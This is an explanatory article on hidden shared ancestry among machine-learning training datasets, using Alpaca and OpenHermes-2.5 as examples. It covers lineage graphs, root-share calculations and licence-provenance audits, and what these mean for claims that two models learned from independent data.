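# Hidden shared ancestry among training datasets and claims that two models learned from separate sources

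## How datasets are made from other datasets

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as sentences, photographs, or questions with answers. A label is the output the model should learn to produce for an example, and it may be one word ("cat") or a page of text. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection, mostly from the web. It is then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular job, such as following instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing finished models, and its scores mean little if the questions were in the training data.

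In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular fine-tuning datasets back to their origins and concluded that datasets built from scratch have become rare. Most teams take an existing dataset and filter it, relabel it, rewrite it or combine it with others. The chain of earlier datasets, collections and tools behind a dataset is its *dataset lineage*. A *lineage graph* shows this as a diagram, with datasets as points and an arrow from each dataset to every dataset made from it. Following the arrows backwards from a dataset leads to its *ancestors*, the datasets and other sources it came from. An ancestor with no earlier dataset behind it, such as a web crawl or an exam archive, is a *root source*.

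Information about where data came from often gets lost as people combine and recombine datasets, according to MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*. Two datasets with different names and publishers can therefore contain the same examples, or the same mistakes, even if neither one's documentation mentions it. This matters to anyone who relies on two models to catch each other's errors.

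### Ways of deriving one dataset from another

The *Alpaca* dataset illustrates most of the operations. A Stanford group (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) released its 52,000 instructions with answers in March 2023. They started with 175 instruction-and-answer pairs that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They gave these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model as examples and had it generate more, for less than $500. Many other datasets were soon derived from Alpaca.

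Alpagasus was made by filtering. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) describes it as 9,000 examples that GPT-3.5 scored highly enough to keep. A filtered dataset keeps its parent's inputs and labels unchanged, including any errors the filter missed. Filtering also adds a selection bias towards the kind of example the scorer rates highly. The rejected examples are usually lost, and without them and their scores, a later user can't tell whether a gap in the data was already in the parent or came from the filter.

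A random sample keeps the parent dataset's proportions, along with its biases and error rate. WizardLM drew 70,000 examples from a pool of 250,000 to match the size of a rival's dataset. Two independent draws of that size would share only about 28 per cent of their examples, so someone comparing the files might take them for mostly different datasets, even though they would have the same biases and kinds of mistake. A list of the drawn rows would show that both came from the same pool, but publishers seldom keep one.

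Relabelling keeps a dataset's inputs and replaces its labels. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write new answers to all 52,000 of Alpaca's instructions. Which errors survive depends on whether they were in the inputs or the labels. *IAPT* (2024) mentions a cleaned copy of Alpaca that corrects made-up content, empty answers and merged instructions (two requests run together as one). New answers can replace the empty ones and many of the made-up ones, but merged instructions remain because they are errors in the inputs. The new labels also introduce GPT-4's own errors. Discarding the old labels makes mistakes harder to find, because one would look first where the old and new answers disagree.

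Peng and colleagues also made a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate the instructions and GPT-4 answer them in Chinese. A translation keeps the topics and assumptions of the original and adds some translation errors, but a search for matching text will find nothing. Only a key linking each row to its original would show the connection, and datasets tend to be released without one.

Having a model rewrite a dataset changes it more. *WizardLM* (2023) describes a method called Evol-Instruct, which its developers applied to all 52,000 Alpaca instructions over four rounds. In each round they picked one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts ask ChatGPT to make the instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps, and cap the addition at 10 to 20 words. The sixth asks for a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT answered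 the resulting instructions, a filter removed failures, and the developers mixed the original instructions back in. The new dataset therefore keeps Alpaca's subject matter, but the wording drifts with every round and the answers come from a different model. It also doesn't record which old instruction each new one came from.

In the most extreme form of rewriting, the parent dataset supplies only a few seed examples, as Self-Instruct did for Alpaca. *MAmmoTH2* (2024) warns that the variety of generated data depends heavily on the seeds, and that a narrow seed set leaves parts of a field uncovered. It also describes two datasets with overlapping seeds, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Each was made by using OpenAI models to expand existing collections of mathematics problems, mainly GSM and MATH.

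Merging combines several datasets into one. The merged dataset keeps every example from its sources, including duplicates, and only the mixture is new. Merging can lose the tags that record which source each example came from. Without those tags, people treat the collection as a single dataset. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 datasets and criticized this practice, which they said was made worse by repeated re-packaging and re-licensing.

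The simplest operation is to upload a dataset again under a new name. The examples can stay the same, but the names of the first publisher and the original terms of use tend to be lost. Peng's GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's instructions, for example, appear under several names. One catalogue entry lists them as *Alpaca-gpt4*. *MAmmoTH2* calls them GPT4-Alpaca in one appendix and lists GPT4-LLM as a source in another. A cleaned copy is called GPT4-LLM-Cleaned. A reader could not tell from the last two names that the data is related to Alpaca.

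Other sources classify these relationships differently. Li and colleagues use five categories and group copying and taking a subset under "direct inclusion", which is also their default label when documentation is no more specific than "based on X". The map of table benchmarks in inwonakng's *table-corpus-lineage* has a separate arrow for borrowing another dataset's method. This distinction is useful because borrowing a method doesn't transfer any examples. Alpaca took both the method and the 175 seed examples from Self-Instruct.

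### The OpenHermes-2.5 family

OpenHermes-2.5 is a fine-tuning dataset from a developer who goes by Teknium. Willison, in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, describes it as over a million examples from various sources. *MAmmoTH2* lists fourteen of them, including Evol Instruct, GPT4-LLM, Platypus and ShareGPT. Alpaca and Self-Instruct are also ancestors of the dataset, though neither is on that list, and at least two routes lead back to Alpaca.

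| Steps back | Dataset | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenHermes-2.5 | Merged many existing datasets |
| 1 | GPT4-LLM | Kept Alpaca's instructions, had GPT-4 write new answers |
| 1 | Evol-Instruct data (WizardLM) | Had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions and answer them |
| 2 | Alpaca | Had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 examples from seeds |
| 3 | Self-Instruct seed set | People wrote 175 pairs by hand |

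Someone who looks one step back sees two unrelated-looking names. The credits don't help much either. In the source list for the first, smaller OpenHermes, on Hugging Face's *OpenHermes 7B* page, Teknium attributes GPT4-LLM to Microsoft and the Evol-Instruct data to the WizardLM team. Both credits are fair, and both go to whoever handled the data last, so Stanford drops out. (That earlier list specifies the 70,000-example release of Evol-Instruct. The entry "Evol Instruct" for version 2.5 is vaguer, so the second route in the table rests on the assumption that it means the same release or a close relative.)

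Careful tracing can recover a missing grandparent dataset. Li and colleagues used language-model agents to read the documentation of each dataset in turn, and their graph of OpenHermes-2.5, traced to a depth of three, includes both Alpaca and Self-Instruct. But they missed the link between Alpaca and GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, so their paper lists this derived dataset among 31 with no ancestors, even though Peng and colleagues say plainly that they reused Alpaca's instructions.

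### Direct reuse and transitive descent

Teknium took records for OpenHermes-2.5 straight from GPT4-LLM, which is direct reuse. The link between OpenHermes-2.5 and Alpaca is transitive descent, meaning that the material arrived through at least one dataset in between. Documentation tends to cover only direct reuse, if it covers anything, so a maker who lists every parent can still leave out most of the ancestors.

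An ancestor's contribution sometimes shrinks very little as it passes from one dataset to the next. Li and colleagues found 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a benchmark on applying mathematical theorems, in Open-Platypus, one of the parents of OpenHermes-2.5. They found 498 in OpenHermes-2.5 itself. For SciBench, a science benchmark of 690 questions, the counts were 526 and 456. So nearly nine in ten of the questions that got into the parent also got into the child, and a model that learned from OpenHermes-2.5 was trained on most of the questions in two benchmarks that are not named among the dataset's fourteen sources. The developers of MAmmoTH2 planned to test on TheoremQA, so they removed it from the Platypus part before training. Their copy of OpenHermes-2.5 therefore has the same documented ancestors as other copies but different contents.

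In other cases, almost no data passes from one dataset to the next. Open-instruct-v1, a merged collection, has Self-Instruct data as a direct parent and again as a grandparent through Alpaca. Li and colleagues give this double route as an example of accidental repetition, and they measured a redundancy rate of 46.48 per cent in the collection, counting only exact matches of instruction, input and answer. The route through Alpaca can't explain much of that figure because, according to Taori and colleagues, Alpaca used 175 seed pairs from Self-Instruct and generated the rest anew. At most 175 examples could have been duplicated that way, so most of the duplicates must have some other origin, perhaps repeats inside one of the parents. An arrow in a lineage graph shows that one dataset contributed to another, but finding out how much it contributed requires examining the files.

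### Redundant channels and common-cause failure

When a failure would be unacceptable, engineers often install two or more components to do the same job, such as a second pressure sensor, a spare pump, or a program that checks another program's output. Each component is called a *channel*, and having more than one is called redundancy. If each of two channels fails once in a hundred demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten thousand.

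Failures are often related. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) defines them as failures of several items from a single cause, when the items would otherwise have been considered independent. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 defines them as simultaneous failures of separate channels that make the system fail, a definition Rausand and Lundteigen quote in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* alongside those of NASA and the nuclear industry. Typical causes are vibration, heat, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance, according to the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, which adds that a reliability model that omits these failures can dangerously underestimate the risk. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that they occur in nearly all complex systems that use redundancy. They are still rare enough that the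 nuclear industry runs an international exchange for records of them, which Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) describe in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

Faulty training data behave more like miscalibration than like vibration, because the fault is in both channels from the beginning and does no harm until the right input triggers it. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes a similar failure in digital control systems, in which a single event triggers one systematic fault in two or more systems at once. Suppose two image models both learned from photographs in which somebody had labelled a poisonous mushroom as edible. Both may be right on thousands of other pictures, but when they are given a picture of that mushroom, the model that was supposed to catch the error makes it too. This is a *joint failure*, in which both channels fail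 on the same input.

The standard defence against common-cause failure is to make the channels different from each other. *Safety engineering guidelines*, from the industrial automation parts maker Festo, includes a checklist in which diversity earns 20 points and staff training only 5. Different technologies, different physical principles and components from different manufacturers all count towards the 20.

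A team that uses one model to answer questions and another to check the answers might expect the two to fail independently because they were trained on different datasets. The team would be making a *separation claim*, which states that the two models learned from data with separate sources. The argument has some merit. A wrong label in one dataset has no particular reason to appear in an unrelated one, and two groups collecting data separately will probably leave different gaps.

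Suppose the first model in that team's system learned from GPT4-LLM and the second from WizardLM's Evol-Instruct data. The datasets have different names and authors, and different models wrote their answers. Text-davinci-003's wrong answers in Alpaca may not have reached either model, which gives some support to the claim that the sources are separate. But the questions in both datasets come from the same 52,000 instructions, which in turn come from 175 seeds. If a subject never came up in Alpaca, GPT4-LLM doesn't cover it, and Evol-Instruct, which mostly asks for harder versions of existing instructions, probably didn't add it.

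## Stating a separation claim and computing shared ancestry

The team that trained its models on GPT4-LLM and the Evol-Instruct data could truthfully say that the two datasets share almost no complete question-and-answer pairs, even though both descend from Alpaca. Whether the team's separation claim is right depends on which of at least five meanings of "separate" it intends.

### Five meanings of "separate sources"

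The team could mean that the datasets share no dataset name, so no source appears in the documentation of both. This is the easiest meaning to check. The team could also mean that the datasets share no examples, so their *record overlap*, the fraction of one dataset's examples that also appear exactly or nearly in the other, is zero. It could mean that they share no root source, or that they share no labelling process, so different people or models wrote the labels under different instructions.

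Finally, it could mean that they share no *data-shaping model*, that is, no model that wrote, rewrote or filtered the data in both. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) counts such a model as a direct dependency of any model trained on the data, unlike a model that only informed the developers' decisions. One example is the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the filter was trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

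Each of these claims can be true while most of the others are false:

| The datasets have no common... | but can still share... | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| dataset name | examples, root, labelling process, model | Someone uploads a copy of a GPT-4-labelled dataset under a new name and credits nobody |
| examples | name, root, labelling process, model | Someone splits one GPT-4-labelled dataset into two halves |
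| root source | examples, labelling process, model | Two museums photograph their own mushrooms, hire the same firm to label the pictures and use the same model to discard blurred ones (for common examples, see below) |
| labelling process | name, examples, root, model | Two firms label the same photographs, which one model had selected, and agree on nearly all of them |
| data-shaping model | name, examples, root, labelling process | Two teams take overlapping samples from a collection that people wrote and labelled by hand |

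Of the twenty possible implications between the claims, only one holds in general. If two datasets have no root source in common, they have no dataset name in common either. Suppose the makers of both had listed some dataset P as a source. Either P is a root itself or the arrows lead back from P to a root, and that root would be an ancestor of both. (This assumes that a name always refers to the same dataset, which is not true of a name like "Evol Instruct".)

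Datasets with different parents can still share an ancestor. Li and colleagues traced two programming datasets, Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K and Evol-Instruct-Code-80k-v1, through different parents to CodeAlpaca-20k, which is three steps back from one and one step back from the other.

Separate roots don't guarantee separate examples, because the roots can overlap. Two crawlers may fetch the same page, and two exam archives may hold the same paper. Li and colleagues built a new dataset from 31 others at the far ends of their graph. They described these as independent original sources, but still had to remove examples that occurred in more than one. Separate roots would guarantee separate examples if no record appeared in two roots and everyone downstream only copied records. Similarly, having no model in common rules out a common labelling process only when models did all the labelling.

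The separation claim a team needs depends on the fault it is worried about. A team worried about wrong answers needs a claim about the labelling process, while a team worried about subjects that nobody thought to ask about needs a claim about the root.

Published work can be imprecise about which kind of independence it claims. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) selects web pages for pretraining if they occur in several existing collections, treating each collection's filtering pipeline as an "independent annotator". The independence must be in the filters rather than the roots, since two pipelines can only agree on a page if both received it. But filters are reused too. FineWeb uses all but one of the heuristic quality rules from an earlier collection, C4, as *GneissWeb* describes, so a page in both collections has passed much of the same test twice.

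### Finding the ancestor set

A lineage graph, which has an arrow from each dataset to every dataset made from it, can test the claim about root sources. The arrows never form a loop as long as each version of a dataset has its own point, because a dataset can only take material from datasets that already exist.

The *ancestor set* of a dataset A contains all of A's ancestors. To find it, one lists A's parents, then their parents, and so on, skipping any already listed, until there are no new ancestors to add. The members with no incoming arrows are A's roots. Two datasets A and B share a root if the same root is in both ancestor sets, or if one of them is a root of the other.

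The ancestor set can be much larger than the list of parents. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing fine-tuning datasets, reports 19 direct sources for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled and 435 sources when traced recursively. The 435 probably includes some datasets more than once, since the paper's whole graph has only 411 distinct datasets. An ancestor set would count each dataset once, however many routes lead to it.

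A search for a dataset's sources can also stop too early. Li and colleagues stopped at any dataset that had no recorded sources or dated from before 2020, so some of the datasets where they stopped were themselves built from earlier material. Two such datasets could come from the same crawl, and comparing the lists would not reveal it.

Even a complete list shows only whether ancestry is shared. Each arrow also needs a number for how much data was taken, to distinguish a dataset that includes ten pages from a crawl from one that includes the whole crawl.

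### Root shares

Let $W$ be a table with one row and one column for every dataset in the graph. $W_{ij}$ is the fraction of dataset $i$'s records that its makers took directly from dataset $j$. If the documentation gives the source of every record, each row sums to 1, except for the rows of root datasets, which are all zeros.

The *root share* $s_i(r)$ is the fraction of dataset $i$ that descends from root $r$. A root is entirely its own material, so $s_r(r)=1$. Any other dataset inherits from its parents in proportion to what it took from them:

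$$s_i(r)=\sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j(r)$$

If $S$ is the table of all these shares, with a column for every dataset and each dataset counted as the whole of itself, then the equations combine into $S = I + WS$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Rearranging gives

$$S=(I-W)^{-1}=I+W+W^2+W^3+\cdots$$

The inverse always exists because, if the datasets are in order from newest to oldest, all the non-zero entries of $W$ lie above the diagonal, so $I-W$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros below. For the same reason, the sum on the right stops after the longest chain in the graph. Each entry of $W^k$ is the product of the fractions along a route of exactly $k$ steps, summed over all such routes. On a small graph, one can compute these sums by hand.

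In each row of $S$, the entries in the root columns sum to 1. The full row sums to more than 1 because material that passed through an intermediate dataset counts both there and at its root.

Animal breeders use the same calculation on pedigrees. In the version Fikse (2009) describes in *Fuzzy classification of phantom parent groups in an animal model*, each animal's row has two entries of one half, for its sire and its dam, and the inverse leads to the expected fraction of the animal's genes from each founder. The geneticist Sewall Wright also computed relationships by multiplying along routes and adding the products, according to *Alternative Ways of Computing the Numerator Relationship Matrix*. Nyman, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Inbreeding and pedigree analysis of the European red dairy cattle*, define a founder's contribution as the probability that a randomly sampled gene came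 from that founder. A root share can likewise be read as the probability that a randomly chosen record came from that root.

Breeders' warnings about pedigrees also apply to datasets. *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse* treats founders as unrelated because their parents are unknown, but acknowledges that this is probably false. Nyman and colleagues point out that two groups of cattle with no known common ancestor may be genetically separate or may just have missing pedigrees. The equivalent mistakes are to assume that root datasets never overlap and to treat an undocumented link as nonexistent.

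When an animal's parent is unknown, breeders invent a "phantom parent" and assign it to a group of similar animals. Fikse proposed splitting the phantom parent between several groups when its origin is uncertain. Someone tracing datasets can similarly add a root called "unknown" and assign it the fraction of a dataset's ancestry that the documentation doesn't explain.

### Shared-root mass

The *shared-root mass* of A and B takes the smaller of the two root shares for every root and adds these up:

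$$M(A,B)=\sum_r \min\big(s_A(r),\,s_B(r)\big)$$

The mass $M$ is 0 if the datasets have no root in common and 1 if they have the same roots in the same proportions. It equals one minus the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. The sum should exclude unknown material, because the unknown parts of A and B may differ. If the unknown fractions are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the true mass could be as high as $M+u_A+u_B$, up to a limit of 1, since A's unknown part might match known material in B, and B's might match known material in A. If each dataset is 10 per cent undocumented, the true mass could therefore be 0.20 higher than the calculated one.

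Suppose a team trains one model on dataset A and another on dataset B. A is 60 per cent P, which is half R1 and half R2, and 40 per cent Q, which comes entirely from R3. B is 70 per cent T, which is 80 per cent R1 and 20 per cent R4, and 30 per cent U, which comes entirely from R5. A's documentation lists P and Q, and B's lists T and U, so a reader who compares them finds no shared source.

The longest route has two steps, which means that $S=I+W+W^2$, and each share comes from multiplying two fractions:

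| Root | Share of A | Share of B | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.30 |
| R2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0 |
| R5 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.30** |

The shared-root mass is 0.30, all of it from R1. If A and B have a million records each, then 300,000 of A's records and 560,000 of B's come from R1. At most 300,000 records can be in both, so the record overlap can't exceed 30 per cent. This limit holds as long as no record is in two roots, neither dataset contains duplicates, and everyone who copied the records left them unchanged.

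It also depends on the datasets being the same size. If B had only 100,000 records, 56,000 of them would come from R1, and all 56,000 could be among A's 300,000. The overlap would then be 56 per cent of B, although the mass is still 0.30. For datasets of unequal size, the calculation should use the smaller number of records for each root, not the smaller share.

For rewritten data, shared-root mass reflects descent and is a poor measure of copying. If we leave out the models that wrote the text, Alpaca's seed set has a root share of 1 in both GPT4-LLM and the Evol-Instruct data, so their shared-root mass is 1 even though they have almost no examples in common.

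### How filtering changes the overlap

The calculation assumes *proportional sampling*, meaning that whatever A's makers took from P has the same mix of roots as P. A random draw satisfies this, apart from small deviations due to chance. Predicting how many records A and B share also requires assuming that the draws from each root were random.

Suppose R1 has ten million records and all the draws were random. B holds 560,000 of R1's records, so any given R1 record has a 5.6 per cent chance of being in B. A holds 300,000 R1 records, so about 300,000 × 0.056 = 16,800 of them should also be in B. The actual number would rarely differ from this by more than about 250. The overlap is under 2 per cent of each dataset, so someone who looked up 50 random records of A in B would find no match about 43 per cent of the time.

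Dataset makers usually filter documents rather than drawing them at random, though. A typical filter scores every document and keeps those above a threshold, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes for classifier-based filters. Running the same filter on the same documents again selects the same subset.

Suppose the makers of P and the makers of T both filtered R1 and kept the same 600,000 records, or 6 per cent of it. That share is within the range reported in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), where five filters applied to a pool of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, left between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the text. If the later draws from P and T were random, A would hold half of the 600,000 records and B 93.3 per cent. About 280,000 would be in both, nearly seventeen times as many as before. Every number in $W$ and the mass of 0.30 would stay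 the same.

Real filters fall between these cases. If each of the two filters keeps 600,000 records and $m$ is the number that both keep, each of those $m$ records has a 0.5 × 0.933 chance of reaching both A and B, so the expected number of common records is about $0.47m$. Two unrelated filters would both keep about 36,000 records, which gives the earlier figure of 16,800 common records. The filters could also keep entirely different records, and then A and B would have none in common even though both descend from R1. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) provides a more realistic value. It compared two widely used quality classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot and found that, of the documents rated high quality by at least one classifier, only about 10 per cent were rated high quality by both. At that rate, $m$ would be about 110,000, and A and B would have about 52,000 records in common.

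At the other extreme, one dataset can contain all of another when both are filtered with the same classifier at different thresholds. FineWeb-Edu contains the pages of FineWeb that scored at least 3 for educational quality, and FineWeb-Edu-Score-2 contains those that scored at least 2. They hold 1.3 trillion and 5.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) out of FineWeb's 15 trillion, according to *GneissWeb*. All of the smaller dataset is in the larger one, because a page that scores at least 3 also passes the lower threshold. If the two were random draws from FineWeb, only about 36 per cent of the smaller one would be in the larger.

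So far the filters have changed only which R1 records survive, but filtering a dataset that mixes several roots can also change the root shares. The makers of A took 600,000 records from P, which is half R1 and half R2. If their filter gave low scores to R1's style of writing, most of those records would come from R2, and A's true share of R1 would be well below 0.30. A filter that favored R1's style could push the share up towards 0.60. The same could happen between T and B, so the true shared-root mass could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60, provided P and T are large enough to supply the records.

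*Nemotron-CC* contains evidence of this kind of shift. Two classifiers rated the same snapshot, and pages from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made up about 0.9 per cent of the documents that one rated highly and about 0.35 per cent of those that the other did. A table of fractions for the whole snapshot would be wrong for at least one of the two selections.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in pedigrees. Breeders choose which animals to mate, but a calf still gets half of its genes from each parent, and chance determines which ones. Dataset makers choose individual records, so $(I-W)^{-1}$ gives only an estimate of the root shares. The estimate is exact only if each record carries a tag for its root or if nobody filtered a mixed parent.

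If the true shares are known, the shared-root mass sets the maximum overlap, and the actual overlap depends on how the records were selected. The size of the root can also set a minimum. If R1 had only 700,000 records, A's 300,000 and B's 560,000 would have to include at least 160,000 in common. With ten million records in R1, there is no such minimum, so a mass of 0.30 is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 300,000 common records. Narrowing that range requires finding out how the filters worked or comparing the files.

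## Following licences, dataset cards and papers back to the source

Before anyone can compute an ancestor set, someone has to find the arrows, usually by reading each dataset's documentation. The publisher often writes a *dataset card*, a page describing the dataset on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. There may also be a paper, and a repository, often on GitHub, with the code that built the dataset. There should be a licence, in which the owner of a work sets out what other people may do with it.

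Researchers have audited licences much more than lineage, because a company that trains on data it had no right to use risks a lawsuit. Licence audits still help with tracing. Anyone who redistributes a dataset is supposed to include its licence, so how often the licence is missing gives some idea of how often the rest of the dataset's history is missing too.

### Tracing a dataset by hand

The procedure is simple but slow:

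1. Start from the dataset's page in the repository. Write down its full name, including the account that published it, and the version and release date.
2. Find the paper and the code. If the page has no links to them, search for the dataset's name and its makers. The sources may be in an appendix, or only in the script that loads them.
3. List every source that any of these documents mentions, including websites, models and software as well as datasets.
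4. Do the same for each source on the list. Stop at a root source or where the documents run out, and note which of the two it was.
5. For every link, record the passage that supports it, how much data the makers took, and whether a document states the link or the tracer inferred it.

For the OpenHermes-2.5 family, part of the record would look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Amount taken | Status |
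|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca → GPT4-LLM | Paper by GPT4-LLM's makers | All 52,000 instructions, none of the answers | Stated |
| Open-Platypus → OpenHermes-2.5 | List of sources | Unknown, though most of its TheoremQA questions reappear | Stated, and supported by comparing the files |
| Evol-Instruct data → OpenHermes-2.5 | List of sources | Unknown | Stated, but the version is a guess |
| Alpaca → GPT4-LLM-Cleaned | The dataset's name, and the paper on GPT4-LLM | Unknown | Inferred |

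A list of only datasets would leave out most of the sources. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced 3,612 popular datasets and found 13,817 other direct or indirect sources. Of these, 33.9 per cent were datasets, and 25.6 per cent were AI models, software and platforms, such as sites that pay people to do small tasks. The rest were content providers, such as newspapers, and descriptions too vague to trace.

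Most model records on Hugging Face don't name a training dataset, and the names that are given can be hard to trace. For *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (2024), Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues collected the records of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from the site in July 2024. Only 9.9 per cent of the models listed any training dataset. In 34,159 cases, the researchers could not match a listed dataset to anything public on the site. Some of these datasets had probably been made private or were hosted elsewhere, and other entries were typing errors, descriptions or usernames.

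Even a dataset name that looks clear can be ambiguous. Some popular models list "wikihow" as training data, which could mean a particular dataset on Hugging Face, another compilation, or the developers' own crawl of the wikiHow website. Names can also change, as when the account "ehartford" became "cognitivecomputations" and its datasets were renamed with it. Anyone following an old reference now depends on Hugging Face to redirect them. Every item on the site has a permanent identifier that would avoid this, but Stalnaker and colleagues found nobody using these identifiers to refer to other people's work.

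The researchers graphed which models came from which and found 684 loops, which must be errors because a model cannot be its own ancestor. In 675 of them, the publisher had listed a model as its own starting point. Popular models have better records, but these are still incomplete. Of the 187 most popular models, 30 per cent listed a training dataset, and the researchers could not find 11 of the 107 datasets they listed.

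### The first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that includes lawyers, traces public training data by hand. For its first audit, in 2023, Mahari and colleagues examined 44 collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies borrowed its method.

The annotators worked in five steps. First, for each dataset, they gathered every licence listed by GitHub, Hugging Face, the catalogue Papers with Code, the dataset's paper or the collection. Second, they looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the code published with it. Third, they identified the type of licence, or marked it "unspecified" if they had found none. Fourth, they sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit to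 the source, or require anything derived from the data to keep the same terms (a *share-alike* condition), and used the strictest terms if there were several. Fifth, they noted background facts, such as who made the dataset and where its text originally came from.

Finding the original text meant going through about 500 papers, and anyone tracing sources today faces the same task, because collections tend to cite the papers on their component datasets without compiling the original sources.

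GitHub listed no licence for 72 per cent of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70 per cent and Hugging Face for 69 per cent. The annotators' search reduced the share with no known licence to about 31 per cent, so in most cases the missing information existed but nobody had copied it to these sites.

The paper's most striking figure is that 66 per cent of the Hugging Face licences it analysed were in a different use category from the author's. It sounds as if two-thirds of the labels were wrong, but most of the mismatches were blanks:

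| Hugging Face compared with the annotators | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Same category, or no licence in either | 655 |
| Hugging Face blank, annotators found a licence | 894 |
| Hugging Face had a licence, annotators found none for the data | 175 |
| Both had a licence, in different categories | 134 |
| **Total** | **1,858** |

The mismatches in these counts come to 65 per cent, not 66. Only 7 per cent of the datasets had two contradictory licences, and in 124 of those 134 cases the Hugging Face licence was more permissive. The annotators suspected that contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

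The existing labels were not very reliable either. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 datasets, but the annotators confirmed the licence category for only 260. A wrong label hinders tracing more than a missing one, because someone who finds no label has a reason to keep looking.

These percentages reflect fewer than 1,858 independent decisions, because five large collections supplied 1,711 of the datasets, or 92 per cent. If one collection's maker handled licences carelessly, the same mistake could count hundreds of times. The annotators also kept datasets that appear in more than one collection.

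### Restrictions missing from the final licence

The Initiative's next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025), traced 3,916 datasets. It checked each dataset's licence, as before, but also the terms of its sources. For example, a website may forbid crawling, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models.

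The paper gives the share of datasets with restrictive licences as less than 33 per cent in the abstract and 25 per cent in the introduction. The reason for the difference is in the detailed results.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
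| Content with a restricted source but no matching restriction in the licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The introduction's 25 per cent is the figure for text datasets alone, although the sentence mentions all three types. It is also about right for the three combined, because 3,717 of the 3,916 datasets are text. The abstract's 33 per cent is the highest of the three figures, so it is a rough upper limit for each type. Both percentages count datasets regardless of size, while the lower rows of the table measure content in tokens of text or hours of recordings.

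The claim that over 80 per cent of the content has restricted sources is accurate for text and video and slightly too high for speech. The auditors gave each dataset one mark for its sources, so a single restricted source puts all of the dataset's content in the restricted group. The 99.8 per cent figure for text therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the text came from restricted sources. The auditors identified which ancestors exist in the lineage graph but didn't estimate each root's share of the content.

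The restrictions are useful here, whether or not they are enforceable, because they can reveal a dataset's ancestry. In text datasets, they often come from OpenAI or another company whose model wrote some of the examples. In speech and video datasets, they often come from YouTube, the source of 69 per cent of the speech hours and 71 per cent of the video hours. Two speech datasets that appear unrelated may therefore both contain material from YouTube, though not necessarily the same recordings.

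Merging datasets into collections makes their licences harder to trace. About 85 per cent of the text collections had non-commercial terms, compared with 25 per cent of the individual datasets. One or two restricted datasets can determine the terms of a whole collection, and Longpre and colleagues found that most collections don't publish the licences of their parts. A user who sees only the collection's page can't tell which dataset the restriction came from.

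### NEXUS and the worst score among the ancestors

Kim and colleagues, who work at LG AI Research in South Korea, automated the search, as Li and colleagues later did for fine-tuning datasets. Their system, NEXUS, uses a language-model agent that starts from a dataset's web page, looks for licence terms and sources, and then repeats the search for each source until it finds no more. The result is a *dependency graph*, which differs from a lineage graph in also containing models, software and platforms. (They call the dataset at the start the "root", the opposite of how a root source gets its name.)

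The agent scores every item in the graph from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest) on criteria such as permission to modify the data. The item's *individual* score is a weighted sum of these. The *aggregate* score replaces each one with the worst found anywhere in the item's ancestry:

$$R_{\text{agg}}(x)=\sum_c w_c \min_{d\in D(x)} R_c(d)$$

Here $D(x)$ contains $x$ and everything it depends on, however many steps back, $R_c(d)$ is the score of $d$ on criterion $c$, and $w_c$ is the weight of that criterion.

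Suppose there are two criteria: permission to modify, with a weight of 10, and the risk of disputes over a model's output, with a weight of 15. A dataset scores 5 on both, for a total of 125. Its first ancestor scores 1 and 5, for a total of 85, and its second scores 5 and 2, for a total of 80. The aggregate score uses the 1 from the first ancestor and the 2 from the second, so it is 10 × 1 + 15 × 2 = 40, lower than the total for any single item in the graph.

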